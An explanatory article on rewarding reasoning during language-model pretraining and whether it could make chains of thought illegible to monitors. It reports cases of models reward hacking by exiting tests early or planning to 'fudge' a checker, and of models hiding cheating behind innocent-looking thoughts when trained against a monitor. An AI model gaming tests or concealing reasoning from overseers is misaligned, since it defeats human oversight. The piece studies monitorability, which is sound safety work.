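# Illegible reasoning from reinforcement learning during pretraining

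## Where reasoning is trained in a language model, and why people read it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This text, which a model writes for its own use, is called a thought, or chain of thought. Thoughts make models better at hard problems, and developers can read them when they want to know why a model did what it did.

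Developers normally train this habit after the model has finished learning from ordinary text, but some researchers want to train it earlier. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues) describes an NVIDIA method in which the model writes a thought before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log-probability of the token that actually follows, whether or not a person could read the thought. So a model might learn a style of reasoning that is useful to it but that no one else can understand, and might keep that style through all later training.

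### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model works through trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and training adjusts its weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

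Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a text of T tokens from the corpus D, and x_{<t} for the tokens before token t. Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes as "knowledge without behavior". The model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what someone asks.

Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but shifts the text towards mathematics, code, long documents and worked reasoning. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole process for six open models. The largest received 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and then about 1.9 trillion of mid-training. Mid-training can matter a good deal despite being smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment where the same reinforcement learning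 recipe greatly improved reasoning in a Qwen model and failed entirely on a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, because the Qwen model already checked and corrected its own reasoning before reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen that behaviour.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to imitate good answers. In outcome reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a checker rewards a correct final result regardless of how the model worded its reasoning. Alignment training is meant to give the model its intended values and conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer.

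This order is a convention, but developers depart from it. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, separately in five domains, then merged the five resulting models and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations to fill the gaps.

Language models train on written reasoning long before outcome reinforcement learning. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens, for example, were synthetic, and they included worked solutions to mathematics problems, reasoning about code, and planning. A model trained on such text learns to predict reasoning that a person or another model has already written. It normally starts writing its own reasoning, and receiving a reward that depends on the result, only during outcome reinforcement learning.

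Moving that reward into pretraining changes both the data and the timing. Outcome reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, whereas a predictive-gain reward needs only text, which is far more plentiful. Training would also begin to select among the model's own thoughts before fine-tuning, which is when developers usually show a model how they want its reasoning to look. Fine-tuning and alignment training would then start from whatever style had formed.

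### Reinforcement learning on text

Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a small numerical example to show how a reward changes what a model writes. Suppose the model can write one of four thoughts for a passage, each with a probability of 25 per cent. Training samples all four and scores them at −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The scores are negative because each thought made the prediction worse than having no thought.

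The next step compares each score with the average of the group, which is −0.55. Thoughts above the average become more probable and thoughts below it less so, in proportion to the distance. After one update, with the step size of the illustration, the four probabilities are about 21, 24, 26 and 29 per cent. The expected score has crept up from −0.550 to −0.528. As the rounds go on the model also gets better at using the thoughts it now favours, and by the third round the best of the four has a slightly positive score and a probability of 44 per cent. (These are invented numbers that show the arithmetic. They do not come from a training run.)

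A real model builds each thought token by token instead of choosing from four. In this method, the update shifts the probability of every token in a thought in the same direction, based on the score of the whole thought. An odd abbreviation in a high-scoring thought therefore becomes more likely, along with the step that helped. Outcome reinforcement learning commonly follows the same routine of sampling, scoring and shifting probability, with the score based on a check of the final answer.

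According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. Strange wording therefore has to appear by chance, at least occasionally, before any reward can make it common.

### Why developers read thoughts

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a large group of researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and safety organisations, gives two reasons for reading a model's chain of thought. First, models often reason aloud even when they could manage without it. Second, nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers to compute each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain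 of thought, which serves as working memory.

The constraint guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that anyone can understand it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use tokens with completely different meanings from the ordinary ones. They expect readable thoughts because models acquire a strong habit of natural language during pretraining. A predictive-gain reward would intervene at that same stage.

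OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that outcome reinforcement learning penalises a model only for bad results, not for the content of its thoughts. This is another reason to expect candour, since the thoughts can include plans that the model would leave out of its answer.

Reading a model's reasoning helped OpenAI detect cheating during training. The company was training a reasoning model, its most advanced at the time, on programming tasks that rewarded it for passing a set of tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the training for cheating. The model in training had found two tricks that worked on almost every task. It could quit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that caused the tests to be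 skipped. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a plain text search, which let them count how many instances GPT-4o had caught. It caught 95 per cent when it saw both the model's thoughts and its actions, but only 60 per cent when it saw the actions alone. With only the actions, it caught 40 per cent of the early exits.

In one such case, the model wrote bluntly that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a checking function so that it always returned true. The researchers patched the loopholes and the cheating subsided. The percentages cover two crude and very common tricks, though, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there may be many others that their monitor never flagged.

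By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most of the settings where it deployed them, both internally and externally, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a monitoring system that examines reasoning, tool use and other signals took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training.

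Developers want a model's thoughts to be monitorable. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. A smarter monitor or a model whose thoughts are easier to follow would both raise monitorability under this definition.

### Illegible, unfaithful, compressed and hidden reasoning

People often run together several quite different reasons why a thought might be of no use to a reader.

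An illegible thought is one that a person or another model cannot follow. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers grade thoughts from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model calibrated against human ratings. The grade measures only readability, so a thought full of mistakes can score 4.

Faithfulness concerns the link between the thought and the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, produced a clean example of unfaithful reasoning on purpose. They gave a model questions with the correct answer already in the prompt and trained it to write out a full derivation anyway. Every line of the derivation is readable, and the model needed none of it. To detect this they compare the probability of the model's answer with the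 thought in place and without it:

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{with}}+\log p_{\text{without}}\right)}$$

A value near 1 means the model needed the thought, and a value near 0 means it did not. The top line has nearly the same form as a predictive-gain reward, which also subtracts a log-probability without the thought from one with it. Training on that reward should therefore favour thoughts that do well on this test, whether or not they are readable. A thought can be faithful, in the sense that the model relied on every step in it, and still be in a private code, meaning wording that is informative only to the model that wrote it.

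Compressed reasoning leaves words out. For example, "n odd, so n² odd, contradiction" is compressed, but anyone with school algebra can follow it. Compressed reasoning becomes illegible only when the reader can no longer supply what is missing. It may become harder to monitor well before that point, since OpenAI found that models with longer thoughts tend to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) treats compression and training against a monitor as separate causes of lower monitorability, and builds different test models for each.

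Deliberately hidden reasoning is reasoning that the model keeps from the monitor. Baker and colleagues produced something close to this when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough training, the model kept cheating while its thoughts came to look harmless. Those thoughts were legible, so a readability grade would not have revealed the cheating. A model could also hide information in innocent-looking prose through its choice of words or punctuation. Liu and colleagues test for such codes by rewording the thought while keeping its meaning. If the answer then becomes much less probable, it depended partly on the exact wording.

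However, a model can fail a rewording test without intending to hide its reasoning. A code can spread through its reasoning because it helps prediction, even if the model has never been monitored and has nothing to conceal. The concern about predictive-gain rewards is mostly that they could produce illegible and perhaps compressed thoughts as a by-product, which would be a problem for oversight even if the model meant no harm.

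### The four claims behind the worry

The argument from an early reward to lost oversight has four steps:

1. A predictive-gain reward leaves the wording of a thought free.
2. Wording that is free drifts away from what people can read.
3. The drift survives later training, including alignment training.
4. Monitoring suffers as a result.

No published experiment appears to have followed one model through all four, and each of them could be false while the others hold.

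The wording of the reasoning may be less free than it would be under the reward alone, because other parts of training can also constrain it. One example is a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model's word choices.

A model that is free to drift away from legible reasoning won't necessarily do so. Baker and colleagues suggest that thoughts in human language will probably be the most useful to a model that has learned from human text, and that reinforcement learning will then strengthen those thoughts. But Korbak and colleagues cite older experiments in which rewards for outcomes pulled models away from legible English. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss. All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it applies to reinforcement learning during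 pretraining only by analogy.

If drift does occur, fine-tuning on readable demonstrations might overwrite it. Developers vary in how much corrective training they give a model, and *What Broke & Why* notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips training on human preferences.

Even a lasting drift might do little damage to monitoring if the monitor can learn the style or can tell enough from the model's actions alone. Monitoring can also get worse without any rewards during pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman record that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Such a decline is not by itself evidence that anyone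 has rewarded thoughts during pretraining.

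## How a thought is rewarded for improving a prediction

The idea of rewarding thoughts for the text they help to predict predates RLP. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) tried it on Mistral 7B, an open model that had already finished pretraining. Some of its problems reappear in RLP.

### Quiet-STaR

Quiet-STaR extends the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that needed questions with known answers. The model wrote out reasoning for each question and was trained on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Good question sets are expensive and cover only some kinds of reasoning, so Quiet-STaR uses ordinary text instead. Writers often leave out steps, such as the obvious lines of a proof, and a model that could fill in those steps should predict the next words better.

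In Quiet-STaR, the model writes a short thought after every token of a passage. In one experiment, each thought was 16 tokens long. Two special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. The researchers initialised both from the model's representation of a dash, because a dash often marks a pause. The model writes the thoughts for all positions in parallel, because writing them one after another would take far too long. Each token in a thought can depend only on the earlier tokens of that thought and the passage before it.

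These interruptions make predictions worse at first, since the model has not been trained on text broken up this way. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a mixing head, a small network that sets how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought relative to the ordinary one. When they removed it and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

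The model writes several thoughts at the same position. Each thought's score is the log-probability of the next few tokens of the real text, and its reward is that score minus the group's average. Training then makes the above-average thoughts more likely. The researchers discarded negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have introduced some bias. They also tried comparing each prediction with one made without a thought, which is how RLP later defined its reward. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other did better, by about half a point on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 3 points on CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions).

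A second loss term trains the model to predict the real text, as in normal pretraining. The model learns to use its thoughts from this term and learns which thoughts to write from the reward.

After training on mathematical web pages, Mistral 7B's score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, without training on either test. Training on more general web text raised the scores less, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. All of these scores are very low by today's standards. In several runs, performance eventually fell later in training. Thoughts made almost no difference to most tokens, and the benefit came from a minority of difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

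### One training step of RLP

RLP has no mixing head, and its thoughts are much longer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a single network both to write the thoughts and to predict the next token. A lagged copy of the same network supplies the no-think baseline. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a document and a random position in it. The text before that position is the prefix.
2. Have the model write 16 thoughts about the prefix, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A fixed instruction asks it to think briefly about what should come next and then continue in the same style.
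3. Add each thought to the prefix in turn, and record the log-probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next.
4. Subtract the log-probability that the lagged copy gives to the same token without any thought. The result is the thought's reward.
5. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and multiply by 16/15. The result is the thought's advantage.
6. Make every token in a thought more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how much one update can change.
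7. Move the lagged copy slightly towards the current model.

Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of a ratio, so the reward for a thought c_t at position t is

$$r(c_t)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c_t)}{\bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

where x_t is the true next token, x_{<t} is the prefix, θ stands for the current weights and φ for the weights of the lagged copy. After each update, the new φ is 0.999 times the old φ plus 0.001 times θ. At that rate the copy takes about 700 updates to absorb half of any change in the model.

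Training uses a single random position per document because writing 16 long thoughts for every token would take far too much compute. The reward is still defined at every position, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues advertised it as a signal that every position receives. With one position per document, a training step takes about 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, the length of thoughts mattered more than their number. The average benchmark score was 41.38 with four thoughts per position, 42.17 with 16 and 41.75 with 32. With a limit of 64 tokens per thought, the score was 11.50, compared with 34.03 for the untouched model. It rose to 38.89 with a limit of 1,024 tokens and levelled off from 2,048. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the loss keeps the wording of thoughts close to that of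 a reference model.

### A worked example

Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage about how plants, algae and bacteria make food, where the next token is "sunlight". A helpful thought would recall that this process runs on energy from the sun. Suppose that the lagged copy gives "sunlight" a probability of 0.10 without a thought, and that the model writes four thoughts instead of 16. With invented probabilities, the arithmetic looks like this:

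| Thought | Probability of "sunlight" after it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.462 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | −0.462 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.693 | −1.386 |

The reward uses natural logarithms, so doubling the probability of the true token always gives a reward of 0.693, whether the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.001 to 0.002. Thought A quadruples the probability, so its reward is 1.386. Thought C leaves the probability unchanged, so its reward is zero. Training still makes Thought C less likely, because zero is below the group's average reward of 0.347.

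With four thoughts, the correction factor is 4/3, which has the same effect as comparing each thought's reward with the average of the other three. For thought A, the other rewards are 0.693, 0 and −0.693, which average zero, so A's advantage equals its full reward. Without the correction, each thought's reward would be compared with an average that includes it, and every advantage would be a quarter too small.

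The loss also divides each thought's contribution by its length in tokens. If a 50-token thought and a 500-token thought have the same positive advantage, each token of the shorter thought gets ten times the weight.

### What the reward measures on average

A single reward depends on the one token that happened to come next. To see what training favours over many documents, we need its average. Let p* be the true distribution of next tokens after a given prefix. The cross-entropy of a predictor q is

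$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\left[-\log q(x)\right]$$

This is how surprised the predictor is on average, and ordinary pretraining minimises the same quantity. The reward is a difference of two log-probabilities, so its average is a difference of two cross-entropies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p^*}\left[r(c_t)\right]=\mathrm{CE}\left(p^*,\bar p_\phi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\right)-\mathrm{CE}\left(p^*,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t},c_t)\right)$$

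A thought therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when the model predicts better with it than the lagged copy does without it.

Suppose a passage continues with "sunlight" 80 per cent of the time and "light" 20 per cent of the time, and that the copy gives each a probability of 0.5. A thought that moves the model to 0.8 and 0.2 gets a reward of 0.470 when "sunlight" follows and −0.916 when "light" does, for an average of 0.193. A thought that moves the model to 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.683 when "sunlight" follows but −3.912 when "light" does, for an average of −0.236. So the reward favours well-calibrated predictions over overconfident ones.

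In real training, though, most prefixes occur only once. A sensible thought that points to "light" gets a bad score if the writer chose "sunlight", and all 16 thoughts in the group are scored against that same word. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) raises this as a general objection to reinforcement learning on pretraining text. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has a definite answer, a sentence can continue in many valid ways, so predicting the next token is only a proxy for good reasoning. Averaging over many documents reduces the noise from individual word choices, but the reward is still a proxy because a thought can also help by predicting a writer's tone or formatting, which is rewarded as much as a correct inference.

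The model writes the thought from the prefix alone, without seeing the next token, so the thought adds no outside information. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thoughts, because it would already extract everything it could from the prefix. Real models gain because they can split a hard computation into smaller steps and write down the intermediate results. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call their reward "information gain", which is best understood as the gain from this extra computation.

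They also prove that the average reward understates what a model could gain by combining its thoughts. In the worked example, the four probabilities average about 0.19. The reward averages their logarithms instead, which is equivalent to a probability of about 0.14 because low values affect the result more. A model therefore earns more reward from consistently useful thoughts than from a mix of very good and very bad ones with the same average probability.

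### The no-think baseline cancels out

Hatamizadeh and colleagues see the copy's lag as a protection against reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. They argue that a copy that never changed would become too easy to beat, and that if the copy followed the model without any lag, the reward would shrink towards zero and training might drift into degenerate strategies.

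On their own equations, however, the baseline has no effect on what the model learns. All the thoughts in a group share one prefix and one true token, so step 4 subtracts the same number from each of them. Step 5 then subtracts the group average, which contains that number too, and it disappears:

$$A^{(i)}=\frac{G}{G-1}\left(\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c^{(i)})-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c^{(j)})\right)$$

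Here G is the number of thoughts in the group and A^{(i)} is the advantage of thought i. If the copy in the worked example had given "sunlight" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.10, all four rewards would have been negative, but the advantages would have been the same.

This makes one of the paper's experiments hard to interpret. The researchers tried four decay rates for the lagged copy and got average scores of 38.82, 39.21, 39.54 and 39.20, the best with a decay rate of 0.999. Under the published algorithm, the decay rate can't change the updates, so either the differences are ordinary variation between runs or the code does something that the equations leave out. Reading the code would show which, but a commenter under the Hugging Face announcement complained that the repository contained only a licence and a PDF.

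If the equations are right, the RLP update is closer to Quiet-STaR than its definition suggests, because both compare thoughts with other thoughts. Researchers can still use the no-think baseline to measure whether thinking helps. But the baseline doesn't train the model to stop thinking when it doesn't help, because the model has to write a thought every time and training only ranks those thoughts against each other.

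### Writing thoughts and using them

A model can improve its predictions by writing better thoughts or by making better use of the thoughts it has written. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, separate the two with a formula from earlier work. In the notation used here, with π_θ(c) for the probability that the model writes thought c after the prefix, the direction of improvement is

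$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c)+\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\right]$$

The first term makes a thought more likely according to how well it helps the model predict the text. The second is ordinary training on the text with the thought in context, which teaches the model to use the thought. Quiet-STaR uses both terms, adding the second through an extra loss. RLP treats the reward as a fixed number and uses only the first term.

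RLP uses the same weights to write thoughts and to predict text with them, so a change in how the model writes thoughts can also change how it uses them. The update is not designed to produce this second effect, and the proof that RLP steadily improves its objective leaves it out. The researchers' four-thought illustration assumes that the better thoughts become more useful, which does not follow from the update rule.

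The paper is also inconsistent about whether RLP includes ordinary pretraining. Its introduction describes an algorithm that "interleaves reinforcement updates with standard likelihood training". But the method section excludes the standard next-token loss from training, and the algorithm as printed updates only the thought tokens. An appendix adds that using one position per document makes it practical to interleave RLP with standard training. Most likely, the reported runs used only the thought update, and a developer could mix in ordinary pretraining. In a mixed run, the model would keep learning directly from human writing between updates on its thoughts.

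### Results before post-training

The main experiment further trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same billion tokens of general pretraining text, one with RLP and the other with ordinary next-token prediction. On a set of mathematics and science tests, the overall average was 30.32 for the original model, 30.85 after next-token prediction and 36.03 after RLP.

The published mathematics averages contain a slip, since they divide the sum of five test scores by six. Dividing by five raises the overall averages to about 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, so the advantage of RLP survives. The corrected figures also show where it comes from:

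| | Original model | Ordinary pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five tests | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Science and general knowledge, three tests | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |

In mathematics, ordinary pretraining on the same text produced most of the improvement that RLP did. RLP's lead was larger in science and general knowledge, partly because ordinary pretraining made the model worse there. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, ordinary pretraining lowered the model's score from 50.08 to 41.95, while RLP raised it to 56.14. A better mix of text for ordinary pretraining might have narrowed the gap.

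RLP uses far more computation per document, so the researchers ran another comparison to allow for that. They gave RLP 170 million tokens from a reasoning dataset and gave ordinary pretraining 6 billion, about 35 times as many. RLP averaged 43.36 and ordinary pretraining 38.04. (These averages leave out one very hard mathematics test, so they are higher than those in the main experiment.)

Unlike Microsoft's RPT, RLP gives partial credit when a thought makes the true token more likely without making it the model's prediction. For a developer, RLP's main attraction is probably the choice of data it allows. With 170 million training tokens from each source, RLP raised the average score from 34.19 to 41.71 using academic papers, 41.62 using mathematics textbooks and 42.13 using material from a web crawl. The reasoning dataset was only slightly better, at 43.36. However, the paper describes the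 web material as question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages, so it was less ordinary than "web crawl" suggests.

The model also got better at predicting text, with its perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles falling from 5.83 to 4.48. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. Hatamizadeh and colleagues contrast this improvement with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can pull a model away from natural language. But this perplexity measures how well the model predicts other people's writing, so it could improve whether or not the model's own thoughts were legible.

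Larger models improved too. After only 250 million tokens of RLP, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens averaged 61.32, compared with 42.81 for a version that had trained normally on 20 trillion. Qwen3-14B-Base, which was already much stronger, rose from 60.66 to 65.00.

They also tested a much earlier Nemotron version, taken after 4 trillion tokens, about a fifth of its pretraining. A billion tokens of RLP doubled its overall average from 12.05 to 24.08 and raised its mathematics average from 21.93 to 50.14. Its MMLU score rose only from 11.59 to 13.10, although random guessing among four options would score 25. A model that scores so far below chance must often fail to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, and the scores alone don't show how much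 comes from better reasoning.

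## Other ways to reward thoughts on pretraining text, and how far they have been scaled

RLP is one of several methods that make a model think before it predicts ordinary text. Researchers at Microsoft, Tencent and Meta have published others, which differ in what counts as a good prediction. They also differ in how much readable reasoning the model has learned before the rewards begin, which may affect the eventual style of its thoughts.

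### RPT: exact matches on hard tokens

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft Research, treats the next token as a question with one right answer. The model reads a text up to some position, writes a thought and then states its prediction. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=x_{\ge t}[1{:}l]\ \text{ and }\ l\in\mathcal{L}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

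Here y is the prediction, l is its length in bytes, x_{≥t} is the real continuation, and 𝓛 is the set of lengths at which a token of the real text ends. A prediction can therefore span several tokens, but it has to match the text exactly and can't stop in the middle of a token.

RPT's reward, unlike RLP's, ignores how confident the model was. In the earlier example, the passage continues with "sunlight" 80 per cent of the time and "light" otherwise. A model that always answers "sunlight" gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that gives each answer as often as it occurs gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So RPT trains a model to give its single best guess, whereas RLP also rewards it for assigning the right probabilities to the alternatives.

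Many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, can be predicted without thought. To skip these, Dong and colleagues first ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and discarded the positions where entropy was low.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger reasoning model. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Training ran for 1,000 steps without a KL penalty, and each step used 256 positions with eight thoughts per position.

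The table gives the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly in held-out mathematics text.

| | Easy positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, without a thought | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Before RPT, with a thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, with a thought | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before RPT, thinking made the model's predictions far worse. The model could reason about mathematics problems but had probably never reasoned to predict the next token of a document, so much of the jump from 3 to 45 per cent must come from learning an unfamiliar task. A fairer comparison is with ordinary prediction, over which the gain is three to four points.

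An all-or-nothing reward also gives little feedback at first. If all eight predictions for a position are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. When Dong and colleagues tried seven versions of the instruction on the untrained model, at least one of the eight predictions was right at only 8.5 to 19 per cent of positions, depending on the version.

RPT also improved the model's performance on other tasks. Its score rose from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 51.2 to 56.3 on a set of 200 mathematics questions. After both versions of the model received outcome reinforcement learning, the RPT version still scored higher on the mathematics questions, 58.3 to 52.7.

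Dong and colleagues chose exact matching partly to prevent reward hacking. They argue that Quiet-STaR's kind of reward tends to produce thoughts that merely repeat the target token. But in both methods the model writes its thought without seeing the target, so it can only "repeat" a token it has guessed correctly, and RPT asks for such a guess at the end of the thought. Dong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for wrong answers, which performed about the same. However, that credit depended on the model's confidence in its wrong answer, not on the probability of the true token, so the experiment does not test RLP's reward.

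### RPT against RLP

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RPT and RLP directly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test, both used the same mathematics text, but RPT scored several tokens per document and RLP only one, so RPT received more feedback. In the other test, on a mixed reasoning dataset, both scored the same number of tokens.

| | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text: RPT | 47.5 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
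| Same text: RLP | 49.6 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| Same number of scored tokens: RPT | 36.7 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
| Same number of scored tokens: RLP | 46.0 | 38.8 | 42.9 |

With the same number of scored tokens, RLP's overall average was 20 per cent higher in relative terms. An appendix to the paper gives 16 per cent, but the published scores work out to 20. RPT barely helped in this test, since the original model already scored 36.0 in mathematics.

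This is probably because a small base model rarely guesses a hard token exactly, so it learns little without RLP's partial credit. RPT needs either a better model or many more scored positions. Dong and colleagues started from a model that could already reason and left training from an ordinary base model to future work. The comparison therefore favours RLP for small base models but does not show which method would do better on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

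### RLPT: predicting a sentence

A single token is a noisy target because a writer can usually continue in several ways. Tencent's method, RLPT, uses a whole sentence as the target and accepts any wording with the right meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) split web text into sentences and had the model either predict the next sentence from the text so far or fill in a missing sentence using the text on both sides.

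A second language model, the judge, compares the prediction with the real text and returns 1 if the meanings match and 0 if they don't. The first version was too strict, because the model being trained often wrote more than one sentence. The researchers then gave the judge several of the sentences that followed in the real text and had it accept any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage. The judge is given the prediction but not the thought, so the wording of the thought has no direct effect on the reward.

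Base models don't follow instructions well enough for RLPT, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on instruction data. This fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement from base model to final model. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 30.6 before fine-tuning, 77.8 after it, and 80.8 after RLPT. RLPT made a larger difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raised the score from 31.3 to 39.4. It did not change the MMLU score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

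On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, RLPT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 20.6 to 27.2. When the researchers then trained both versions with outcome reinforcement learning, the gap narrowed, with the model scoring 27.6 without RLPT and 29.9 with it. Outcome reinforcement learning could therefore provide much of RLPT's improvement, at least in mathematics. RLPT's training data also included a curated set of mathematics questions and answers, so the improvement did not come from web text alone.

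### Thinking mid-training: imitation before rewards

At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, put a long stage of imitation before the rewards. Their recipe, which they call thinking mid-training, has three steps:

1. A teacher model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, goes through general web text and mathematical text and inserts thoughts wherever an intermediate step would help.
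2. The student model trains on half of this text by ordinary next-token prediction, and so learns to reproduce both the original writing and the teacher's thoughts.
3. On the other half, the teacher marks only where a thought should go. The student writes its own thought and its own continuation, and gpt-oss-120b judges whether the continuation matches the real one well enough. The reward is 1 or 0.

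As in RLPT, the judge compares only the continuations and does not grade the thought.

The researchers used Llama-3-8B for their main experiments because it had not been through mid-training. They averaged its scores on five mathematics and science tests before and after a final stage of outcome reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each mid-training run used between 10 and 11 billion tokens.

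| Mid-training | Before outcome reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary text | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Imitation of the teacher's thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 33.9 | 38.4 |

Imitation made the largest difference to the final scores. The rewards added nearly 12 points at first, but outcome reinforcement learning then reduced their advantage to less than 4. The thoughts grew longer on average as the rewards rose, so training did not compress the reasoning in this case.

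The recipe did much less for Qwen3-8B-Base, a stronger model. The average of its five published scores was 59.0 before mid-training, fell to 42.9 after imitation and rose to 59.5 after the rewards, so the rewards did little more than undo the damage from imitation. (The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match the scores beside them.)

The style in which a model reasons at the start matters for legibility. Before the rewards begin, the student has trained on billions of tokens of text that another model has annotated with thoughts. RPT's model also began with an established way of reasoning, and RLPT's models had trained on instruction data. RLP's developers instead applied it to base models with no such preparation. Even those models were only partly free of an existing style, since the pretraining text of a recent base model can contain a lot of worked reasoning.

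### Fast Quiet-STaR: removing the written thoughts

Quiet-STaR is slow to use because the model writes a thought after every token. In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the delay while keeping the benefit. They trained models with thoughts of 16 tokens, then 12, then 8, so that the models had to reason in fewer and fewer tokens.

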